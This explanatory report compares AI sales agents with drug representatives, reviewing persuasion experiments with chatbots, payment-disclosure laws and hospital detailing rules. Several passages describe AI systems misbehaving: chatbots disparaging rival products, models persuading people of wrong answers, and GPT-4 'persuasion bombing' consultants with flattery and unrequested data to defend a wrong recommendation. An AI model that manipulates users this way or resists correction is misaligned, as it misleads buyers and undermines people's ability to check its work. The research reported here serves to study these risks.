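Research on drug sales visits found that representatives seldom mentioned serious harms. In the book experiment, researchers kept transcripts of 1,207 conversations with chatbots told to persuade, which show how AI agents treat a competitor's product. The researchers listed eleven sales strategies, six that promote a book and five that disparage one, and had three AI models record which ones appeared in each description. Human coders largely agreed with the models' labels.

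For each conversation, the researchers calculated how unevenly the chatbot had used each strategy:

Δ = share of sponsored books described with the strategy − share of other books described with it

They reversed the sign for disparagement, so that a positive Δ always means treatment that favours the sponsored book. In simplified form, they then estimated

chance of choosing a sponsored book = a + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁

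where a depends on the model and the version of the chatbot. Each β is the increase in that chance when a chatbot goes from using a strategy evenly to using it only in the sponsored books' favour.

| Strategy | Average Δ for the unlabelled chatbot told to persuade | β |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books | 96 points | No clear link |
| Connecting sponsored books to the reader's own tastes | 65 points | 11.8 points |
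| Caveats and warnings about other books | 55 points | 20.9 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions of other books | 42 points | 18.9 points |

Criticising the alternatives therefore predicted success better than praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their strategies as each conversation developed. A reader who already leaned towards the sponsored book might have prompted the chatbot to criticise the others. Any effect of praise was also hard to detect, because the chatbots heavily praised sponsored books in almost every conversation. To test whether a strategy works, researchers would have to tell some chatbots to use it and others not to.

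False praise was rare, and only about three percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. Many of the caveats about the other books may have been true, but a reader who heard drawbacks for four books and none for the fifth could still get a distorted comparison. Similarly, an AI agent selling a diagnostic program could mislead a hospital by giving accurate warnings only about competing programs.

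### AI against paid human persuaders

The book experiment had no human salespeople, so it can't show whether an AI agent sells better than a person. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human persuaders in a quiz. Researchers assigned 888 people to answer ten questions each, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for success. On each question, the persuader was told to argue for either the correct answer or a wrong one. The quiz takers were paid for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

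| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers followed correct advice | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers followed wrong advice | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy with correct advice (70.2% when alone) | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice (70.2% when alone) | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Compared with human persuaders, the AI helped people more when it argued for the truth and harmed them more when it argued for a falsehood. Its persuasiveness could support either side of the old debate about drug promotion, depending on what the seller tells it to argue for. But in a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 did not clearly beat the human persuaders overall, although it was better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

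*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with debating champions and canvassers from a British fundraising firm, a harder test than comparing it with paid quiz participants. In 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, the human and AI persuaders argued for positions on British policy or asked for donations. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared them with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

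| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion after talking to them | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by about four points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. Without those limits, it wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

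A text-chat comparison favours a persuader that can type quickly. Drug representatives mostly talk to doctors in person, and people speak far faster than they type, so an AI agent may have a much smaller advantage over a representative than over a human who is typing.

In the part of the study most like a sale, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The donations were real, but the stakes were small. When the researchers asked people to decide on a new donation about four and a half months later, neither kind of earlier conversation had a detectable effect.

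Effects on opinions also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A company would probably have to keep talking to its customers to maintain its effect on their opinions, much as drug companies keep visiting doctors.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders in earlier studies. Most of the variation between studies was related to the model, the subject and the form of the conversation. The AI may have done better in the 2026 experiments because they used long conversations with newer models.

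*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that recent models were more persuasive than human campaign material. It tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Conversations with AI about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But a conversation of about seven exchanges gives people much more time and argument than a video of 30 to 60 seconds, so some of the gap may come from the format.

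### Do more persuasive models say more that is false?

A seller can try to make an AI agent more persuasive by changing its instructions or its training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested such methods with 19 models and 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues. They also used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

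Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Instructions to focus on facts and evidence were the most effective of eight sets, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple request to be as persuasive as possible.

The fact-heavy instructions also made some models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under these instructions, and 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than ten claims and 78% accuracy under other instructions. A typical fact-heavy conversation would therefore contain nine or more inaccurate claims, and other conversations about two at most. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The combinations they tested shifted opinions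 by 9.4 points on average, with 16% of claims inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points but it became no more persuasive. Training open models on successful conversations made them more accurate without a clear change in persuasiveness. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims at once. A company that made its AI sales agent check its facts might therefore lose few sales.

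An honest agent might not gain sales either, because listeners seldom noticed errors. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Under those conditions, buyers would not reward an honest agent, and its accuracy would depend on the seller or an outside check.

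Later research only partly supports the advice to use many facts. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instructions and found no overall benefit. The effect of GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, while other models improved slightly. The link between persuasion and inaccuracy may therefore vary by model. It may also vary by product, since the chatbots in the book experiment used less analytical language for sponsored books than for others.

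### When a model argues for its own answers

In all these experiments, the AI argued for something other than itself. An AI that argues for its own reliability is closer to a system that people overuse. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which Kate Kellogg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues found this behaviour. In the study, 72 staff at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious clothing company and recommend one of its brands for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when the consultants questioned the model's answers.

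GPT-4 often defended its original recommendation, even when it was wrong, and did so in three steps:

1. It added statistics and further information that supported its first answer.
2. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised more care, but kept its conclusion.
3. If the questions continued, it drew on a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the consultant.

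MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested, which could overwhelm their judgment. Nobody had told the model to sell anything. The consultants' questions often brought out more arguments for the same answer, although companies that ask staff to catch an AI's mistakes usually assume that questioning it will help. Kellogg and her colleagues advise people to check facts outside the chat and to have a separate AI system criticise the first one's output.

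The study is weak evidence about how often people give in. The researchers observed what GPT-4 wrote when consultants challenged it, and Walsh doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong answer as a result. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, which may be consistent with the figure of 72 if 244 took part and 72 of them tried to check the answers. The critic Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business task may have had no correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 was not necessarily defending an error when it defended its recommendation.

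*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using questions with known answers. Participants answered 30 hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much people still relied on it.

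When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up following the assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without those answers, they followed the two assistants 38% and 48% of the time, a difference the researchers did not consider reliable. Participants could not tell from the conversations alone that an assistant had been wrong every time.

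This supports the idea that false beliefs about a product persist when buyers can't check results. A hospital might soon stop trusting a poor program if it saw the outcome of every prediction, but might keep following it if it saw few. In a further experiment, participants did see the correct answers, and they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also raised trust in AI advisers more than in human ones, so early success on easy tasks could lead people to trust an AI system too much on hard ones.

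The result of Liu and colleagues' quiz was more hopeful. Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about four by the tenth, mainly because people increasingly rejected its wrong answers. They became more sceptical after it argued for a wrong answer when they were confident of the right one. These quiz takers could answer 70% of the questions correctly on their own, while a test group for the harder questions in the other study got 47% right, about the same as guessing. People can use their own knowledge to recognise that an AI is unreliable, but they are least able to do so on the questions they most need help with.

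An AI might also persuade people more by explaining less. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models a doctor who has found no disease and then learns that an AI disagrees. The AI may have spotted an abnormality the doctor overlooked, or it may have seen the same things and judged them differently. The doctor gives more weight to an overlooked abnormality because it is new evidence.

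Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor would put the chance of disease at 80% if the AI had spotted something new, and at 35% if it had only judged differently. If the AI shows its reasoning, the doctor changes the diagnosis only in the first case, when the chance is above 50%. If it hides its reasoning and both explanations seem equally likely, the doctor's estimate is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 35% = 57.5%

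and the doctor changes the diagnosis every time. A seller could therefore gain from leaving an AI's answers unexplained. In the model this can also help patients, because some doctors would otherwise reject good advice to avoid looking less skilled than a machine. Li and colleagues did not test either prediction on real doctors.

### AI agents and human representatives

Cost is the clearest difference between an AI agent and a human representative. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation. An AI agent needs no wages and can talk to many people at once.

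A cheap sales conversation is useful only if the buyer stays for it. Policy conversations in the comparison with debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, much longer than most of the Neurontin visits, and the researchers paid the participants. Sellers of AI sales agents may also exaggerate the savings. In *The “AI Agent As Coworker” Narrative Is Nonsense*, McPartlin, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes advertisements by the start-up Artisan that urged employers to "Stop Hiring Humans". McPartlin argues that a decade of earlier sales technology did little to raise salespeople's productivity.

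AI can easily tailor messages to individuals, but the evidence that this makes them more persuasive is mixed. In their 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models details such as a person's age, politics and existing opinion, which increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings, including research in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. Tailoring may matter more in sales than in politics, because a customer's tastes and needs affect which product suits them. That would fit the book experiment, where chatbots that tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes succeeded more often.

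Drug representatives relied on notes about each doctor. An AI agent could remember all its earlier conversations in full, but none of these experiments followed a customer and an agent over months of contact. Repeated conversations could renew an effect that would otherwise fade, but they could also give customers more chances to notice the agent's errors, as happened in the quiz.

The AI succeeded without meals or samples, which suggests that conversation can be persuasive on its own. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But the canvassers were strangers in a text chat, without the familiarity a drug representative builds over years of visits. The experiments don't show whether an AI agent could replace that relationship, or whether it would do as well with a doctor who feels obliged to a rival's representative.

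### Air AI and the overselling of AI sales agents

Companies already sell AI sales agents to other businesses. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued one of them, Air AI, accusing it of deceiving its customers. According to the FTC (2025), Air AI sold small businesses and entrepreneurs coaching, an "Access Card" for its services and licences to resell them, and advertised its conversational AI as able to replace human customer service staff. Perkins Coie, a law firm, says the company also claimed its technology was better than full-time human sales agents.

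The FTC alleged that Air AI told buyers they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and that it promised refunds to those who didn't earn enough but rarely paid them. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000. A buyer can see fairly soon whether a sales agent brings in money, but that is little help if the buyer has already paid and the seller refuses a refund.

Air AI and its owners later agreed to a settlement banning them from selling business opportunities. The proposed order sets an $18 million judgment but suspends most of it because they can't pay. The FTC would receive $50,000 for the buyers, a fifth of the largest loss it alleged for a single customer. Because the case settled, the allegations were not tested at trial.

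In this case, people allegedly oversold AI with promises of income and refunds, which sellers have long used for other products. The FTC did not allege that an AI agent had persuaded the buyers. The case is therefore a reason to distrust companies' claims about AI sales agents, but it is not evidence that such agents can sell an unreliable product.

### The untested sale of an unreliable AI system

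None of these experiments had an AI agent sell another AI system. The book experiment came closest to a sale, but its sponsored products were as good on average as the alternatives. The quiz researchers knew which answers were wrong, but their participants were accepting advice one question at a time rather than deciding whether to adopt a system.

Researchers could combine the two designs. They could offer people a tool that is right 85% of the time, for a task where using it makes money only if it is right more than 90% of the time, and let them earn or lose real money by using it. Some participants would read a plain account of the tool's test results, while others would talk to an AI agent told to sell it. If more of the second group bought the tool and kept using it, the difference would measure how much overuse the agent had caused. A version with a tool that is right 95% of the time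 would show whether the same agent could also persuade wary participants to use something worthwhile. The researchers could also show only some participants the result of each use, to find out how quickly experience corrects the beliefs created by a misleading sales pitch.

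## The US law that made payments to doctors public

The US Congress chose to publish industry payments instead of banning them. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, requires drug and device companies to report the payments that appear in Open Payments.

Publishing payments could lead patients to question advice from doctors who take company money, doctors to decline payments that others can see, and companies to pay different people or pay in different forms. Lawmakers have begun to require disclosure for AI too, by making companies identify their chatbots, so it matters which of these effects researchers have found.

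### What companies must report

According to CMS's *Reporting Entities*, a company must report if it operates in the United States and makes at least one product that Medicare, Medicaid or the federal children's insurance programme pays for. Drugs count if they need a prescription, and devices count if their maker must get FDA approval or notify the agency before selling them. Companies report research payments, general payments such as meals and speaking fees, and any stake that a doctor or their close family holds in the company.

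The law at first covered payments to physicians and teaching hospitals. Since 2021 it has also covered payments to physician assistants, nurse practitioners and several other kinds of advanced practice nurse.

Companies don't have to report small payments to a doctor unless the year's total exceeds a threshold. CMS's *Data Collection* lists the 2026 thresholds as $13.82 for a single payment and $138.13 for the year's total. If a company buys a doctor ten $13 lunches in a year, it doesn't have to report any of them, but an eleventh brings the total to $143 and the company must report all eleven.

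CMS publishes each year's records by 30 June of the following year, after clinicians have had a chance to check them. Anyone can search for a doctor by name and see which company paid, how much and for what. Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $1.15 million. In 2020 the device maker Medtronic paid $1.11 million to resolve allegations that it had misreported payments to a neurosurgeon, according to the National Law Review. The payments related to company events at a restaurant that the surgeon and his wife owned.

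Companies have continued to pay doctors large sums. In a 2024 letter in *JAMA*, Sayed, Ross and colleagues counted $12.1 billion in payments to doctors from 2013 to 2022. CMS lists $14.67 billion for 2025 alone, but that includes $9.5 billion for research and $1.25 billion in ownership stakes. It also covers far more recipients. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026) counts 667,898 physicians, 362,261 other clinicians and 1,327 teaching hospitals. The totals can't show whether the law worked, because payments might have grown faster without it.

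### Patients rarely looked

In *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues surveyed 2,180 American adults in September 2014, shortly before Open Payments published its first records, and again two years later. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont already had state laws that made payments public, so people there served as a comparison group. About 65% of patients had seen a doctor who had received a payment in the previous year, but by 2016 only 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had received money. The new database had made no detectable difference to that share.

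Awareness that the information existed rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to the comparison states, but most of that difference came from a fall in awareness there.

Publicizing the payments may have reduced patients' trust in their own doctors, which Congress did not intend. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, looked at the 1,388 respondents who had kept the same doctor. On a scale from 5 to 25, trust in that doctor fell by 0.56 points relative to the comparison states, from an average of 20.5. The fall did not depend on whether people knew that their own doctor had taken money. The comparison group had only 144 people, so the estimate should be treated with caution. If it is right, refusing payments did little to protect doctors from the loss of trust.

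### Fewer doctors took money where payments were public

Before the federal law, researchers could seldom see payments in states that did not require disclosure. *Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) used nationwide payment records that twelve drug companies had published, mostly because legal settlements required them to. The records covered $316 million paid to 316,622 doctors between 2009 and 2011.

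| State law | Doctors who accepted a payment | Average payment per licensed doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Payments open to the public (3 states) | 11% | $221 |
| Reports to the state, kept confidential (3 states and Washington, D.C.) | 37% | $334 |
| No disclosure law (44 states) | 42% | $411 |

After adjusting for other differences between states, the researchers estimated that payments per doctor were 49% lower in states that made them public. They took that percentage directly from a logarithmic scale, and the usual conversion gives about 39%. Payments in states that kept the reports confidential did not clearly differ from those in states with no law. Companies had to do similar paperwork whether the reports were public or confidential, so publicity seems to have mattered more than the work of reporting.

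Payments in Minnesota fit this explanation. The state's law covered payments above $100, and the records there contain 18 payments of $99 but only three of $100. States with no law had 2,806 payments of $99 and 2,260 of $100. The Minnesota counts are small, but they suggest that somebody was keeping payments below the threshold.

However, the three states that published payments had also banned most gifts to doctors, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest*, a 2026 review, so some of the gap may come from the bans. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using Massachusetts, where companies had been under the state's rules since 2009 but payments first went online in November 2010. After that date, payments per doctor fell by about 30% relative to other states (36% on the researchers' logarithmic scale). This result comes from only one state, though, and when the researchers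 repeated the test as if each of the other states had published its data instead, between 5% and 10% of these false tests produced a drop at least as large.

### What happened to prescribing

Patients and insurers gain from fewer lunches only if prescribing changes as well. Five research teams have tested this on different laws.

The earliest study, by Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues, examined laws that Maine and West Virginia passed in 2004. It compared antidepressant and statin prescribing in each state with that in two similar states, according to O'Reilly (2012) in *Early sunshine laws show little effect on prescribing*. Chao and Larkin studied the stricter Massachusetts law of 2009 in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, following 5,730 doctors in five states and 262 drugs over four years. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) studied the same law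 in *Let the Sunshine In*, using one large insurer's records, but compared only doctors in counties on either side of the state border.

Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, compared 1,249 doctors in border counties. The federal law introduced disclosure in New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, while Massachusetts and Vermont already required it under state law. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, studied the federal law's 2021 extension to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, using doctors as the comparison group.

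| Researchers | Law | Change linked to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Pham-Kanter and colleagues | Maine and West Virginia, 2004 | No substantial shift from brands to generics |
| Chao and Larkin | Massachusetts, 2009 | About 4% fewer prescriptions for promoted brands |
| Guo and colleagues | Massachusetts, 2009 | Brands down by 31% to 56%, depending on the type of drug |
| Li and colleagues | Federal law | 7% fewer new prescriptions for branded statins |
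| Nadeem and colleagues | Federal extension, 2021 | Generic share up by 0.23 percentage points |

The laws explain part of the spread. Maine released its data only on written request. Patients in West Virginia could not see what any individual doctor had received, so doctors there had little to fear from publicity. Branded antidepressants even had a share 3.7 percentage points higher in Maine than in New Hampshire, though slightly lower than in Rhode Island.

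Besides requiring disclosure, the Massachusetts law banned gifts, restricted meals until a 2012 amendment, and required companies to train staff and audit their own compliance (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025, *From symbolism to substance*). The paper cites earlier research by King and Bearman in which gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did. The effects in the two Massachusetts estimates therefore can't be attributed only to disclosure.

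The figures also differ from each other by a factor of about ten. The 4% comes from UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which describes a somewhat smaller sample of doctors at academic medical centres. Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020) gives the larger figures, with falls of 46–54% for branded statins, 50–56% for antidepressants and 31–32% for antipsychotics.

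The 4% estimate is easier to believe than falls that large, which are hard to reconcile with the research on meals. The largest estimate in that research, Grennan and colleagues' 34% for statins, implies that ending every meal relationship would cut prescribing by about a quarter, not a half. Generic prescriptions fell too, although generic makers rarely pay doctors. Guo and colleagues suggest that doctors under scrutiny became more careful about whom they diagnosed. Some other change in Massachusetts, or among that insurer's customers, could also have lowered both branded and generic prescribing.

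The federal estimate is small in absolute terms. The newly covered doctors each wrote an average of about 0.4 new branded statin prescriptions a month for the patients in the data, so a 7% cut is roughly one fewer prescription per doctor every three years. Among the third of doctors with the highest drug spending before the law, the cut was 15%. The comparison is less reliable because doctors in the comparison states wrote only 0.1 a month and had less room to cut back.

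Nadeem and colleagues considered their result too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up 85% of these clinicians' prescriptions before 2021, which left little room for improvement. They also measured the generic share of prescriptions, which would hardly change if clinicians prescribed fewer of both brand-name and generic drugs, as Guo and colleagues found in Massachusetts.

Timing is the best clue to how the laws worked. Chao and Larkin detected a fall before Massachusetts had released any data, and Li and colleagues found the clearest federal effect after companies began recording payments in August 2013 but before CMS published them. Patients can't have been responding to unpublished records. Doctors may have changed their behavior in advance to avoid looking biased, or sales representatives may have visited them less.

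According to UCLA Anderson Review, the Massachusetts law reduced prescribing of drugs in their first year on the market less than prescribing of older ones. If sales representatives mainly told doctors about new developments, losing contact with them should have affected prescribing of new drugs most.

In that account, the doctors who took the most money hardly reacted, although the published article attributes the decline mainly to heavy prescribers of brand-name drugs. Both can be true if many of those heavy prescribers had taken only modest payments. Chao and Larkin suggest that ending conflicts of interest altogether might require bans.

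### How companies adapted

Companies can also read Open Payments. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (*The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, 2021) tracked $100 million in payments from the makers of 16 diabetes brands to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. They used machine learning to match each doctor and drug in a newly covered state with a close equivalent in a state that had already published payments. On average, monthly payments did not change significantly after the federal data went online.

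The average may hide increases for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. *Are disclosure laws the cure for conflicts created by pharma payments* (Guest, 2019) describes an earlier draft of the study, which found that 14% of doctors received significantly more after payments were made public. The researchers thought companies were using the database as market intelligence, because it shows which doctors also take money from competitors. Manchanda told Guest that companies seemed to move money towards their more loyal doctors. These details are uncertain, because the draft also found an average fall of 2% that is not in the published version.

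This null result is consistent with the fall in payments that Chen and colleagues found, because Guo and colleagues measured only what happened after publication. Doctors and companies had known since 2013 that the records would be published, and Guo and colleagues would have missed any cuts made before publication.

Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, studied a longer period, 2012 to 2019, and found that four large companies bought meals for fewer doctors after the federal law. In the average state bordering Massachusetts, the number fell by about 890 a year relative to Massachusetts. Travel payments showed no clear change, but the same researchers' 2025 article reports that they fell by 44% in Maryland relative to Massachusetts. With 16 yearly totals or fewer behind each estimate, the results evidently depend heavily on which states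 are compared.

Some companies appear to have paid larger sums to fewer doctors. Among doctors who accepted more than $100 a year, those in the three states with public records received considerably more than those in other states. Speaking fees and meals made up a smaller share of the money, and consulting fees a larger share. Chen and colleagues see this as a possible move towards formal, useful work, but they could not check how companies had labelled the payments. Companies may also have favoured consulting contracts because they are easier to defend in public than meals.

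### When disclosure makes advice worse

In these studies, the disclosure is made through a database. Laboratory researchers have studied a more direct kind, in which people learn of an adviser's conflict of interest as they receive the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had some participants estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view gave them a suggestion. The estimators earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Some estimators paired with these advisers were told about this incentive.

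Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Cain and colleagues give two reasons. An adviser expects a warned listener to discount the advice, and so inflates it to compensate. The adviser may also feel that exaggerating is morally acceptable because the listener was warned. Listeners did discount the advice, but not enough.

Whether disclosure helps depends on which of these changes is larger:

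listener's error = adviser's exaggeration − listener's discount

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest exaggerates a value by $4 and the listener discounts it by $1. The listener's estimate is then $3 too high. If disclosure leads the adviser to exaggerate by $8 and the listener to discount by $3, the estimate is $5 too high, even though the listener is more sceptical.

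Later experiments had mixed results. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, again found that disclosure led advisers to give more biased advice. Deck and Tracy, who gave advisers a reputation to protect in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also conclude that disclosure can make matters worse, but that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In other experiments, feedback, penalties or social norms weakened disclosure's harmful effect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results carry over to medicine, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

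The Sunshine Act has not clearly backfired in this way. Prescribing of promoted brands fell or stayed much the same after disclosure. Because the payments appear on a website, doctors do not warn patients in conversation and then feel licensed by having done so. The experiment is closer to a sales talk in which the seller must declare its interest at the start.

An AI sales agent feels no guilt that a warning could relieve, but if a label reduced sales, the company could make up for it by giving the agent more aggressive instructions. In the e-book experiment, labels and a warning barely reduced how often people chose sponsored books. The experiment could not detect this kind of response from a company, because the instructions were written by researchers, who had no sales to protect.

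### Does Open Payments cover AI firms?

Whether an AI company must report its payments to doctors depends on what it sells. A company whose software marks possible bleeding on brain scans must report the lunches it buys for radiologists if it had to notify the FDA before selling the software and Medicare pays for its use. Under the federal regulation, Medicare's payment counts even if it is part of a larger hospital fee. Companies that sell only note-taking software, which the FDA generally doesn't review, or offer hospitals only a general-purpose chatbot don't have to report.

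A further exemption lets large technology companies report only the payments related to covered products if those products bring in less than 10% of their revenue. Such a company could report a dinner about its cleared scanning software and omit one about its AI assistant. These limits add to the problem that most authorised AI devices have no payments on record.

The law's list of recipients suits drug marketing better than software marketing. MSMS's *Review Open Payments Data Attributed to You by May 15th* (2026), a notice from a Michigan doctors' association, names physicians, several kinds of nurse and assistant, and teaching hospitals. The list doesn't include the purchasing managers and heads of technology who help choose a hospital's AI systems. Open Payments would also have no record of an AI sales agent that spent an hour persuading a doctor but gave the doctor nothing.

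### Rules that make AI sellers identify themselves

Newer laws require disclosure in the conversation itself. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act set this requirement to apply from 2 August 2026. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to sell goods or services by deceiving people about its artificial identity. Utah's 2024 law, amended in 2025, requires a business to say that it is using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human.

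Under these rules, buyers learn whether they are talking to an AI, but not who pays for it or which product it is instructed to promote. The Utah and Maine laws also protect consumers, so they may not help a hospital buying software.

Advertising rules come closer to addressing the conflict of interest. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and to name the advertiser and whoever paid. The largest platforms and search engines must also keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. Whether these duties apply to a chatbot depends on how regulators classify it.

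| Rule | What it reveals | Whose behaviour it is most likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Open Payments | Which companies paid which clinicians | Clinicians, who may decline payments |
| Article 50 and the three state laws | That the seller is an AI | Buyers, who may become more sceptical |
| EU labels on advertisements | That a message is an advertisement, and who paid | Buyers, who may discount it |
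| EU advertisement archives | What advertisers have shown to the public | Companies, which may avoid claims that outsiders would criticise |

Most of the AI rules therefore depend on buyers, and the evidence from Open Payments is weakest on that point. Patients rarely looked at the records, and those who had heard about payments could not easily tell what to do about them. A notice in a chat is much harder to miss than a government website, but a buyer who sees it still has to judge how far to discount a particular claim.

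The better-supported effect of publishing payments is that doctors decline them. This depends on a named person who can refuse the money and whose reputation could suffer from taking it. An AI sales agent has no such reputation, but the people who buy from it do. A law could require AI vendors to report what they give to anyone who helps a hospital choose software, even if that person is not a clinician or the FDA does not review the product.

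Lawmakers could also require companies to publish the instructions they give their AI sales agents. Few buyers would read them, but competitors, journalists and researchers could, much as researchers have used Open Payments far more than patients have. Companies might then tone down instructions that tell agents to disparage rival products or hide a sales motive, though they might also learn from each other's instructions which pitches sell.

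## Hospitals that restricted sales visits, and visits by independent educators

Disclosure laws let a doctor accept lunch from a drug company as long as the company reports it. Between 2006 and 2012, some US teaching hospitals went further and restricted where sales representatives could go in the building and what they could give doctors. Health systems and insurers have also paid for educators with no product to sell to visit doctors. A hospital that buys AI could adapt both approaches.

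### Restrictions at 19 teaching hospitals

*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) studied 19 academic medical centres in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania that had restricted detailing. It compared 2,126 doctors at these centres with 24,593 similar doctors who worked under no such rules. The data covered 16.1 million prescriptions for 262 drugs in eight classes. For each doctor and month, the researchers calculated each drug's market share, meaning its share of the doctor's prescriptions in its class. They compared how market share changed among doctors at the 19 centres after the rules began with how it changed among the other doctors.

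Before the rules, a promoted drug had an average market share of 19.3%. Afterwards, that share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to its share among the comparison doctors, while the average share of an unpromoted drug rose by 0.84 points from 14.2%. A doctor who wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a drug class would have written about 176 for a typical promoted drug, down from about 193.

That is a relative fall of 8.7%. It is larger than the rise of a few per cent in prescribing after a first payment in the Part D event study. It is smaller than the cut of about a quarter that Grennan and colleagues' statin estimate implies if all meals ended. This order is plausible because the centres weakened relationships built up over years but did not end them.

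Promoted drugs lost market share in six of the eight classes: drugs for cholesterol, acid reflux, high blood pressure, insomnia, attention deficit disorder and depression. The share of promoted diabetes drugs and antipsychotics did not clearly change. According to I.M. Matters (2017), the falls for cholesterol, blood pressure and depression drugs ranged from 0.84 to 2.32 points.

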